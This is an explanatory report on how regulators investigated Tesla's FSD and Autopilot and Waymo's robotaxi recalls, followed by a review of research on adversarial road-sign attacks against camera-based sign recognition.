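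Other requests concern FSD's alerts to the driver. In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A silent message reaches only a driver who looks at the screen, though Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since false alarms are less annoying when they are silent. NHTSA asks for any studies Tesla made of how the change affected drivers' ability to recognise that they had to intervene. It also asks how long the system takes to detect each kind of poor visibility, and which kinds it cannot detect.

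NHTSA then lists 15 public statements and asks whether each implies more capability than FSD has. Tesla wrote that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video stating that FSD struggles in fog, rain and direct sunlight. When a driver asked whether they could now text while using FSD, Musk answered, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes".

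Tesla's answers were due on 12 August. On 6 August, NHTSA extended the deadline to 23 September for eight requests, including those on the radar document, the crash data and the strategy for keeping drivers engaged, according to its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026). The investigation appears to be still open in December 2026, with no recall and no published finding on whether the cars have a defect.

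### Tesla's defence and its crash figures

Tesla has argued to regulators and in court that it repeatedly tells drivers the system cannot drive the car by itself and that they must be ready to intervene at all times, Newsday reports. The company also maintains that FSD makes driving much safer. Its chief financial officer reportedly said that a car using FSD was "10x safer" than one driven by a human, and Musk has shown a chart claiming "85% less crashes". (An 85 percent reduction would make it roughly seven times safer.)

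In a June 2026 letter drawing on a Reuters investigation, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal explained why these figures are weak. Tesla compared crashes in which its cars' airbags deployed with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, a broader category. If towing were twice as common as airbag deployment, this alone would make Tesla's cars look twice as safe. Tesla also compared its cars with the average vehicle on US roads, which is much older and has fewer safety features.

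Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active at impact or in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If a driver takes over during a dangerous manoeuvre and crashes eight seconds later, Tesla's figures would therefore not attribute the crash to FSD. Tesla also depends on data the car sends over the mobile network, which may not arrive if there is no signal or the crash destroys the antenna.

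None of this proves that FSD is more dangerous than an unassisted driver. The senators are critics of the company and don't offer a corrected figure. Nobody outside Tesla can easily calculate one, because NHTSA does not require manufacturers to report how far their cars drive.

Even a well-made comparison would measure FSD and its human supervisor together, without separating FSD's performance from the supervisor's corrections. It would also average over driving that is mostly in good visibility, so FSD could perform very badly in low sun without noticeably changing the average. NHTSA has now asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for mileage in glare, fog or dust, which a crash rate for those conditions would require.

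Outsiders have trouble checking individual crashes too. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of late crash reports from Tesla, which blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed (NHTSA, 2025). According to *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026), Tesla blacked out the description of events and the software version in its reports on two fatal crashes in October 2025, in which its cars had stopped in live freeway lanes. The Dutch vehicle authority approved FSD in April 2026, which counts in Tesla's favour, but it kept its safety review confidential at Tesla's request.

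### Why supervisors stop watching

Tesla's defence depends on drivers supervising the system as instructed in the manual, which people are bad at. When a driver is steering, the car drifts as soon as their attention lapses, but a driver supervising a system that steers well gets almost no such feedback, because most lapses have no consequence. If FSD needed rescuing once in 1,000 hours, a person using it for an hour a day would go nearly three years between emergencies on average, and with each uneventful trip they would have more reason to think watching was unnecessary.

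As a result, improving the system can make the driver less attentive. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error every 100 hours and the driver catches 99 percent of these errors, so one gets through every 10,000 hours. Engineers then reduce the error rate tenfold, to one every 1,000 hours, but the driver relaxes and catches only 90 percent. One error still gets through every 10,000 hours. These numbers are invented, and a real driver's attention may fall by more or less, but a developer cannot assume that the driver will keep catching the same share of errors.

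Poor visibility makes the problem worse because drivers form their trust in FSD mostly on clear days. Glare can also blind a camera while the driver, shaded by a sun visor, still sees the road well enough. The driver can't tell that the camera is blinded unless the car gives a warning.

### The Autopilot investigation

NHTSA had already examined driver inattention in Autopilot, a simpler Tesla system. Autopilot combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the car in front with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The agency's engineering analysis, EA22002, ran from June 2022 to April 2024 and covered just over 2 million cars.

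NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. Investigators excluded 489 for reasons such as another vehicle being at fault, Autopilot being off or too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. In 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, such as on wet pavement. In 111, the driver had apparently turned the wheel and accidentally switched off the automatic steering, while cruise control kept the car moving.

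The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) gives the time for which an attentive driver could have seen the hazard in 109 of them:

| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In 59 of the 109 crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. Investigators could reconstruct the driver's reaction in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of these, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before the impact, and in 78 percent the driver did not steer or steered less than a second before it.

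These percentages cover only crashes. If an attentive driver braked in time, NHTSA usually had no crash to count, and drivers without any assistance also crash because they look away. The percentages therefore cannot be used to estimate how often Autopilot users stop watching the road, or how much more often they do so than other drivers. But they make it unlikely that most of these hazards appeared too suddenly for anyone to react.

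NHTSA also found that the drivers in these crashes had passed Tesla's attention checks even though they were not engaged enough to brake for something in plain view. After comparing Autopilot with similar systems from other manufacturers, the agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" because it combined weak checks on the driver with a system that was easy to switch on and had loose limits on where it could be used. When a driver tried to adjust the steering, Autopilot resisted and then switched its own steering off. The other systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed. NHTSA thought Tesla's design could discourage drivers from taking part, and that the name "Autopilot" encouraged them to trust the system too much.

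The investigation was about the driver's role, so it offers little explanation of why Autopilot did not react to the obstacles. NHTSA describes these situations as beyond what the system could detect or plan for, but does not distinguish learned components from ordinary software.

### The recall and its remedy

In December 2023 Tesla recalled every car with Autopilot, conceding that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". The remedy was a software update with five parts, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists:

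- an optional setting that turns Autopilot on with one pull of the lever, and turns off both steering and cruise control if the driver overrides the steering
- stricter attention checks when the car approaches traffic controls away from highways
- closer monitoring just after the driver switches Autopilot on
- a one-week suspension for drivers whom the system has repeatedly cut off for inattention
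- larger warnings, placed higher on the screen in two models

By the end of 2025, 98.8 percent of the recalled cars (2,007,492 of 2,031,220) had the update, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). This figure counts installations and does not measure whether drivers pay more attention.

On the day NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked, described in *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). It had already found 20 crashes in updated cars, spread across all three groups. Without mileage data, that count cannot show whether the crash rate had fallen. In more informative tests, the agency covered the cabin camera and found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. The one-pull setting, meant to prevent accidental loss of steering, was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers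 could change it while driving. NHTSA has apparently not published a conclusion on whether the remedy is sufficient.

### Driver's fault or design defect?

There is a serious argument for holding the driver responsible. Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive, and a driver who ignores an obstacle in plain view for five seconds has neglected a duty that every driver accepts. Cruise control also makes it easier to stop paying attention, and few people would call it defective for that. Strict monitoring also has drawbacks, since drivers who find it irritating may cover the camera or stop using the system. If FSD prevents more crashes than it causes, discouraging its use would lead to more deaths, but Tesla's crash figures are too poorly constructed to show that it does.

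The argument for a design defect begins with manufacturers' ability to predict that drivers will react late. NHTSA found the same late reactions across all versions of Tesla's hardware, in people who had passed Tesla's own checks, which suggests that the cause was not just individual carelessness. Other manufacturers had made different choices, showing that an alternative was available. NHTSA concluded that the gap between what drivers expected and what Autopilot could do had led to "foreseeable misuse and avoidable crashes", and linked such misuse to at least 13 fatal crashes.

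A manufacturer's warnings also count for less when its public statements contradict them. In 2025 Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Tesla to explain a feature that appeared to recommend FSD to drowsy drivers. She noted that the manual required an attentive driver at all times and cited a Tesla statement that an update would "reduce the need for driver attention".

A court can find a driver negligent in a particular crash, and a regulator can still order a design change that makes other drivers less likely to do the same. The design matters more for preventing crashes, because Tesla can alter 2 million cars with one update but has no comparable way to change how their drivers behave. On the evidence from Autopilot, NHTSA was right to treat the weak controls as a defect.

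It is even harder to blame the driver in glare, fog and dust. In most of the Autopilot crashes that NHTSA could time, an attentive person would have seen the hazard for several seconds, but fog and dust obstruct human eyes as well as cameras, so even a watchful driver may see the obstacle late. In its July letter, NHTSA also suggests that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. If so, they needed a warning from the detector that failed, as well as being told to pay attention.

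## Waymo's robotaxis, school buses and closed freeway lanes

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a taxi service with nobody in the driver's seat. Its cars can send questions to a person elsewhere, but they don't have the person on board whom Uber and Tesla relied on to catch the software's mistakes.

Waymo had 4,488 driverless vehicles by November 2026 (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). They operate in 15 US cities (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). The cars share their driving software, apart from differences between hardware generations, so in effect the same driver operates the whole fleet.

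In October 2025, Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week, a distance that would take someone who drives 13,000 miles a year about 150 years. At that rate, a mistake the software makes once in a million miles happens about twice a week, while a human driver with the same weakness would probably never discover it. Waymo owns all the cars and can update their software within days. It has done so several times since 2025, with mixed results.

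### The school bus recall

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm (a hinged stop sign), because children may be about to cross. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and drove away past the stop arm on the other side.

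NHTSA knew of only this incident, from a media report, when it opened an evaluation on 17 October. Given how far the fleet drives, the agency thought earlier incidents were likely. The Austin school district later documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools documented six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus.

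Waymo explained the fault in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software has features that keep a car from obstructing "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. On 20 August 2025 Waymo released a version that changed how the software predicts other road users' intentions. This version sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and moved the car off to clear the path while the stop arm was still out.

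The fault came from combining parts of the design that are each reasonable alone. A taxi shouldn't block a bus, and a driving system needs to predict what others will do. Similarly, in Tempe, discarding an object's history did little harm until the labels became unstable. The new predictor could have looked like an improvement if Waymo had tested it only on how accurately it forecast other vehicles' movements.

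The fleet had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before the release that introduced the fault. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, points out that if the failures were new, the earlier miles were driven by different software and did not predict how the new release would behave around school buses.

Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a fix ahead of the normal release schedule. All 3,067 affected cars received it between 5 and 17 November, before Waymo filed the recall. The new software no longer prioritizes getting out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a bus with its signals on.

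Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and reported no collisions. That count omits at least seven of Austin's 19 incidents, either because nobody issued a citation or because Waymo attributed them to something else. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the school district wrote that Waymo's updates were "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". It asked the company to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, a week after the last car received the fix, Topka (2025) asked on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether Waymo had done so or planned to. Koopman reports that Waymo refused the district's request.

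### Asking a person for help

Remote assistance is advice that a person at a distance gives to a driverless vehicle when it sends a request. The vehicle keeps driving itself.

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students. It was daylight and the weather was clear. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The road has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account based on video, gives the sequence:

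1. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for the bus, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars overtook the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed.

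Nobody was hurt. Six vehicles passed the bus, and people were driving five of them.

Up to the third step, the system handled uncertainty as it should. The car had stopped while it was uncertain, which was both safe and required by law. The answer it received then led it to drive on, which was a violation. Asking for help had moved the decision, and the risk of error, from the software to a person.

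Suppose Waymo's cars are unsure about one stopped school bus in 50 and ask an agent, who wrongly answers "No" one time in 100. The cars would then pass one stopped bus in 5,000 because of a wrong answer. If the fleet meets 10,000 stopped buses a week, that is two violations a week, even if the software never makes a mistake on its own. These numbers are invented, but any error rate above zero will lead to repeated violations in a large enough fleet.

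The remote agent is not a fully independent check either. People who assist a car remotely depend on what its sensors send them, so a view that confuses the software may also confuse them. In Austin, four drivers had gone past the bus before the agent answered, which might have made it look as if the bus was not loading. The NTSB has not reported what the agent could see or why the agent answered "No".

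A wrong "No" is also far more serious than a wrong "Yes", because it sends a car past children rather than holding up traffic for perhaps a minute. A cautious design would make a wrong "No" harder to give, for example by requiring two people to agree before the car moves, or by keeping the car in place for as long as its cameras show an extended stop arm. Forty days before the incident, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo what part remote assistance plays at stopped school buses, and what criteria the car or the agent uses to decide that the car may proceed.

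Remote assistance can also run short of staff. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped at intersections, and videos of them spread on social media. Paoletto mentions the episode only briefly, but a hypothetical example shows how a shortage could arise. If 500 cars each ask one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about four agents can handle the work. If the traffic lights go dark and every car needs an answer every two minutes, the work rises thirtyfold, and cars have to wait if there are fewer than 125 agents.

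Stopping is usually a good fallback for a single car that can't handle a situation. It works much less well when hundreds of cars in one city stop at the same time, because they block the streets for everyone, including fire engines. Engineers who assess the fallback one car at a time would miss this problem.

### Did the fix work?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, an inquiry into whether a recall fixed the problem it was meant to address. It covers 2,895 vehicles. Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) quotes the agency's filing. "A majority" of the incidents NHTSA had identified in its earlier evaluation happened after 17 November 2025, when the last car received the fix. The total number of incidents is confidential. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no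 citations since March.

The share of incidents that came after the fix depends on how long each period was. The faulty version was in wide use for about two months before the fix. Suppose NHTSA counted incidents over the following six months, and the cars met school buses equally often throughout. Three quarters of the incidents would then fall after the fix if it had changed nothing, and 60 percent would if it had halved the rate. The majority therefore shows that the cars kept passing school buses, which the recall was supposed to end, but it does not show that the fix had no effect.

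The incident of 12 January suggests one reason violations may have continued after Waymo's December fix. In December, Waymo had described cars that were stopping for a bus and then moved off because they seemed to be in its way. In January, a person wrongly answered the car's query about whether the bus had its signals on. If that was the whole cause, the fix could have worked as intended without preventing the incident. Several faults can produce the same violation, and Waymo's filing mainly addressed one, though it also mentioned other, unspecified improvements around school buses.

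The reported lack of citations since March is encouraging, but it is limited evidence of improvement because schools close for the summer and a violation leads to a citation only if it is recorded. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while Atlanta depended on people who happened to be watching.

Human drivers pass stopped school buses too, as five of them did on East Oltorf Street. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do so. Koopman estimates, in what he calls a back-of-the-envelope analysis, that Waymo's record is perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. He also reports that only 2 percent of drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again. Comparing Waymo with that figure is a little unfair, because one person meets few school buses while the fleet meets them every school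 day. A fair comparison needs the number of violations per stopped bus. In its December 2025 letter, NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered one.

### Closed freeway lanes

Paoletto writes that Waymo's cars drove on California freeways for years before the company began offering public rides there in November 2025. Within six months, they were driving into construction zones. Waymo describes the spring incidents in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a later filing on the autumn incidents.

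| Date in 2026 | Entries into closed lanes or zones | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 April | One car, Phoenix | Review by Waymo's safety committee |
| 19 April | Five events, Phoenix | Limits on freeway driving until Waymo had improved its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars, San Francisco Bay Area | New limits, recall of 3,871 cars, return to freeways from 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | At least eight incidents | Software update on 6 November |
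| A few days later | Three cars, US 101 near Burlingame | California's restriction on 11 November, second recall on 19 November |

In Phoenix, the cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and entered construction zones planned in advance. Waymo could partly deal with this by giving the fleet better information about closures. In May, the cars drove between cones marking off a lane. According to Waymo, the cars had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both.

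The June remedy addressed each of these causes. It improved how cars recognized construction zones, gave the zones higher priority relative to other hazards, and made a car slow down when it detected that it might be in one. Waymo also expanded what remote assistance could do for a car that had entered a construction zone. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

Slowing down when uncertain is sensible, but it does not help if the software is confident that a coned-off lane is open. Cones are hard to interpret because they temporarily override the painted lines and the map, and each crew places them slightly differently.

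Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes in clusters, the pattern a common-cause failure produces in a fleet. Three cars entered the same closure near Burlingame. Human drivers misread cones largely independently of one another, but cars with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same cones. One car's experience there doesn't help the next unless Waymo passes the information on.

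After the Burlingame incident, California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars in the state, determined that Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports. The department also cited a car that seemed to be trying to get around a highway patrol traffic break, in which officers deliberately slow all the traffic behind them. The department's restriction on driverless freeway driving will stay in place until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then also suspended freeway driving in other states.

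The company filed two recalls on 19 November. It had no remedy yet for closed freeway lanes, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events. Until it has a remedy, the protection comes from excluding freeways from the operational domain, which works better than any of the updates did because it doesn't depend on the car recognising a closed lane.

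The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic by hand. A Waymo car was involved in a collision after something briefly blocked its view of an officer whose directions it had followed. Waymo has not published a detailed cause. If the software dropped the instruction once it could no longer see the officer, the fault resembles the one in Uber's tracker. Waymo finished updating its cars to address this on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

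### Fewer injuries and repeated violations

Waymo's main defence is that its cars injure far fewer people than human drivers do. When it announced the school bus recall, it told Bloomberg Law that it had "twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers", a reduction of about 92 percent (*Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). Waymo's researchers have also published similar comparisons in scientific journals. They divide the fleet's injury crashes by the miles it has driven and compare the result with the rate for human drivers on similar roads in the same cities.

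This is stronger evidence than Tesla's crash figures because there is no driver in the car whose corrections could make the software look safer than it is, although Waymo employs the people who make the comparison. People often don't report minor injury crashes to the police, which lowers the recorded human crash rate and makes Waymo look worse by comparison than it is. But the human average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a system can beat it by a wide margin and still be less safe than a sober, attentive driver.

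The crash counts are also small. Suppose, using invented figures, that the human benchmark predicts 60 pedestrian injury crashes over the distance the fleet has driven, and the fleet has five. The ratio is 12, but with only five crashes, the role of chance means the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 37. Even the low end would be a large improvement. Deaths are rarer still, so a low injury rate does not show whether the cars also kill fewer people.

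A single crash is weak evidence of average safety, as one in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car in a line of traffic near her school and hurried across the road between two stopped vehicles. A Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit her, causing minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). With the braking limit Uber used, 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 4 metres to stop from that speed. If the girl came into view closer than that, no driver going at 17 mph could have stopped in time. But a careful driver might have gone more slowly beside a line of cars outside a school. The NTSB and NHTSA are still investigating.

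Waymo's figures, even if they are right, are compatible with everything in the school bus investigation. If human drivers caused 100 injury crashes over some distance, one of them involving a stopped school bus, a fleet with 80 percent fewer of the other crashes but five times as many around school buses would cause about 25 in total. That fleet would be much safer overall, even though it would be much more dangerous to children getting off a bus. In practice, the problem might not even appear in the injury figures, because a car can pass stopped buses many times without hitting anyone.

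A reader of Koopman's article asked whether many fewer deaths and injuries would be worth some worse behaviour in a few rare situations. They probably would be if those were the only choices, but Waymo can keep its cars away from a situation they handle badly, as it has now done with freeways. The Austin school district asked for something similar, a pause during the hours when children travel to and from school. Some passengers would then ride with human drivers, who by Waymo's figures are more dangerous. The added risk is small for a few hours a day in one city, and Waymo should have accepted the request until it could show that the fix worked.

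### Were learned components at fault?

No public document establishes that a learned component caused any of these failures, but the filings allow some guesses. In the school bus recall, a new method of predicting what other road users will do set off the fault. Developers usually build such predictors with machine learning, so Waymo's may be learned too. The preference for not obstructing a bus may well be a written rule. If both guesses are right, Waymo changed a learned component, and an older rule acting on its output caused the violation.

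Neural networks almost always do the work of recognising cones, closure signs and flashing lights in camera images. So a learned component probably contributed when cars failed to recognise construction zones, and perhaps also to the car's uncertainty on 12 January. The faulty priorities on freeways could have come from either learned or conventional software. A further recall in May 2026 seems to concern how the cars made decisions more than what they recognised. On faster roads, the cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026).

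Koopman raises another possible explanation, end-to-end learning, which some developers use to train a single system that turns sensor data into driving decisions. He would expect such a system to struggle with rare situations that have their own rules. For example, a stop sign on the side of a bus has a different meaning from one on a post, and it appears far less often in the training data. He does not claim that this is what happened at Waymo.

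NHTSA may know more, because its December 2025 letter asked for video of each incident alongside the paths the software had predicted for other road users and the path it had planned for the car, with a brief explanation of each decision. These records could show whether the software perceived the bus incorrectly, predicted its movement incorrectly or planned the wrong path despite perceiving the bus correctly, but not necessarily why a learned component produced the wrong output.

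An engineer who finds a faulty rule can rewrite it and check the new version against the requirement. To fix a learned component, developers usually add examples of the situation it mishandled and retrain it. They can confirm that the new version handles the recorded failures, but they need further testing to find out whether it handles cones set out differently. Retraining can also make the component worse at something else.

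The recall system was designed for physical parts and measures success by how many vehicles have received the remedy. The June freeway recall fully met that measure, with every car updated in two weeks, but the cars were entering closed lanes again by October. For software, a regulator needs to know the failure rate per encounter before and after the update. By the 3/n rule, Waymo's cars would need to encounter about 3,000 stopped school buses in a row without a violation to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they pass fewer than one in 1,000. A large fleet could collect that evidence quickly during term time, provided that a source independent of the car checks whether it stayed stopped.

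## Experiments with altered road signs

The failures of Uber's, Tesla's and Waymo's cars were unintentional, but an attacker can also make a camera system fail by using an adversarial example. This is an image that has been changed, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a network gives a wrong answer. Road signs became a standard test case because they matter for safety and anyone can walk up to one.

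### Why a small, chosen change works

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels takes 3,072 numbers, three for each pixel. A very simple classifier might multiply each number by a weight, add the results and output "stop sign" if the total is high enough.

Suppose every weight is +1 or −1, and someone changes each of the 3,072 numbers by 0.01. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel, and the total typically shifts by 0.01 × √3,072, or about 0.55. If every change lowers the total, it falls by 0.01 × 3,072, or about 31, which is about 55 times as much for the same size of change to each pixel.

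A classifier can tolerate random noise larger than the smallest chosen change that fools it. The ratio between the two is the square root of the number of values in the image, so it grows with the size of the image. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proved a relation of this kind for linear classifiers. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a ratio of at least 15 for a linear classifier in an example with 2,500 values. Neural networks are not linear, but *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) argued that they are close enough to linear for many tiny changes to add up in the same way.

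A newer explanation is that networks are easy to fool because they accept too wide a range of images for each label. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, generated images that a network labelled "cat" with over 90 percent confidence, many of which look like pure noise to a person. These images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of one kind of object vary in roughly 20. If the "cat" region fills nearly all of image space, a picture of a dog is always close to it. The figure of 3,060 may be too high, because the search started from random noise, which already varies in every direction, but a second method gave a lower bound of about 500, still far above 20. Across 18 networks, those with smaller regions were harder to fool, which is consistent with this explanation.

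### The RobustBench record

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers create adversarial examples during training and teach the network to label them correctly. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures how well this works. Its main test uses small photographs of ten kinds of object and lets the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 steps out of 255, about 3 percent of the range. A network's robust accuracy is the share of images it still labels correctly whatever change the attacker makes within that limit. Nobody can try every change, so the leaderboard runs a fixed set of strong attacks, and the resulting score is an upper bound on robust accuracy. One network's score fell from 75.28 percent on the standard attacks to 73.10 percent after a stronger one.

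The National Academies wrote that researchers had not got much beyond 70 percent, and that is still true. In April 2026 the best network on RobustBench had an accuracy of 73.71 percent under attack and 93.68 percent on unaltered images. An ordinary network scored zero under attack and 94.78 percent on unaltered images. The best entry from 2018 scored 44 percent under attack, so there has been progress, but the current record dates from 2024. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found no network newer than 2024 among the 98 in this test. Researchers may have lost interest in the benchmark or run out of ways to improve.

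The 98 robust networks are also less accurate on unaltered images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points in Bunzel's comparison with ordinary networks of the same or similar design. A carmaker using one would be accepting more everyday mistakes in return for protection against an attack that may never come. The loss of accuracy is even greater with formal verification. One network on the leaderboard is proven to withstand every permitted change on 32 percent of the images, but it labels only 45 percent of unaltered images correctly. The National Academies note that such proofs cover narrow classes of change and do not scale to large networks.

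None of these scores applies directly to a sticker on a sign, because the benchmark allows a tiny change to every pixel, while a sticker makes a large change to a few.

### The stop-sign stickers

A change that works in a digital image can easily fail on a street. The camera may not register very faint changes, and printers reproduce colours imperfectly. The attacker controls the sign but not its background. As the car approaches, the sign grows in the image, the angle shifts and the light may change, so one fixed pattern has to work in many different images. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) tested small signs printed on office paper and found that the attack's success held up across viewing angles but fell with distance.

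Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, showed that an altered sign could fool a network from a range of distances and angles. They put black and white stickers resembling graffiti on a real stop sign, aiming to make a network they had trained on 17 common American signs read it as a 45 mph speed limit. They photographed the sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away, and the network read it as the speed limit every time. The margin was sometimes small. From 5 feet at 45 degrees, the network gave the speed limit a probability of 0.37 and the stop sign 0.31. A second design, which looked more like ordinary graffiti, worked in 10 of the 15 positions.

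The researchers also filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it at up to 20 mph, and tested the network on every tenth frame. It classified the sign as a speed limit sign in 84.8 percent of those frames. A second network, trained mostly on German signs, misclassified the sign in 12 of the 15 stationary positions and in 87.5 percent of the video frames.

The study did not test a car's vision system, although it became famous as a demonstration that stickers could fool self-driving cars. The researchers had full access to both networks. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it, whereas a car has to find the sign in a whole street scene. With rougher cropping, the share of images read as the chosen speed limit fell to about 70 percent for the first network and 60 percent for the second. Within months, a reply stated its finding in its title, *Standard detectors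 aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues then adapted their method to a detector, and *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported the first success against the sign recognition in a commercial car.

### Four production cars

A successful attack on one car is weak evidence about cars in general. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They borrowed or rented the cars and agreed with the manufacturers not to reveal exactly which models they had tested, so they list five that include the four (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson).

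The researchers rebuilt three published attacks, including the one by Eykholt and colleagues, all meant to stop a car from recognising a sign. Because a production car's software is secret, they designed each pattern against one of two public networks, hoping it would also work on the car. Two cars recognised stop signs and three recognised 25 mph signs (one did both), giving five pairings of car and sign and 30 combinations once each attack and network was included. They tested each combination three times, driving at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure in sunshine.

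The car recognised the sign on every run in 28 of the 30 combinations and missed it on every run in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The attacks therefore succeeded 6.67 percent of the time overall, compared with an average of 51.6 percent in the original papers' tests on unfamiliar networks. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8 percent, never worked in these tests.

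The average is reassuring if an attacker picks a car and a pattern blindly, but less so if the attacker rents the right car model, tries several patterns in private and keeps the one that works. Three runs is also a small sample. If the runs are treated as independent trials, three successes out of three are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, and three failures with one as high as 63 percent. The evidence is somewhat stronger than that because each run gave the car many looks at the sign.

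### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues found a possible reason for the failures. They placed a sign in view of each of four stationary cars for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there. These cars keep a recognised sign in memory until they have passed its location.

This makes hiding a sign much harder, because the attack has to work at every moment of the approach when the car could recognise and store the sign. If there are five such moments and the attack works at each with probability 0.5, it hides the sign throughout the approach with probability 0.5^5, or about 3 percent. Making the car detect a sign that isn't there requires only one success, which happens with probability 1 − 0.5^5, or about 97 percent.

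Wang and colleagues applied this reasoning to the sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues, using the network the attack was designed against. The attack's average success rate was 56.8 percent per image, but its calculated success rate over a car's whole approach to the sign was 6.6 percent. The calculation treats the moments of the approach as independent, but errors come in runs, so hiding a sign is probably somewhat easier than these figures suggest, and faking one is probably somewhat harder.

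But memory can't be the whole explanation. The one car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign recognition, and the car on which two attacks succeeded does have memory. Without access to the software, Wang and colleagues could not establish why that car was more vulnerable.

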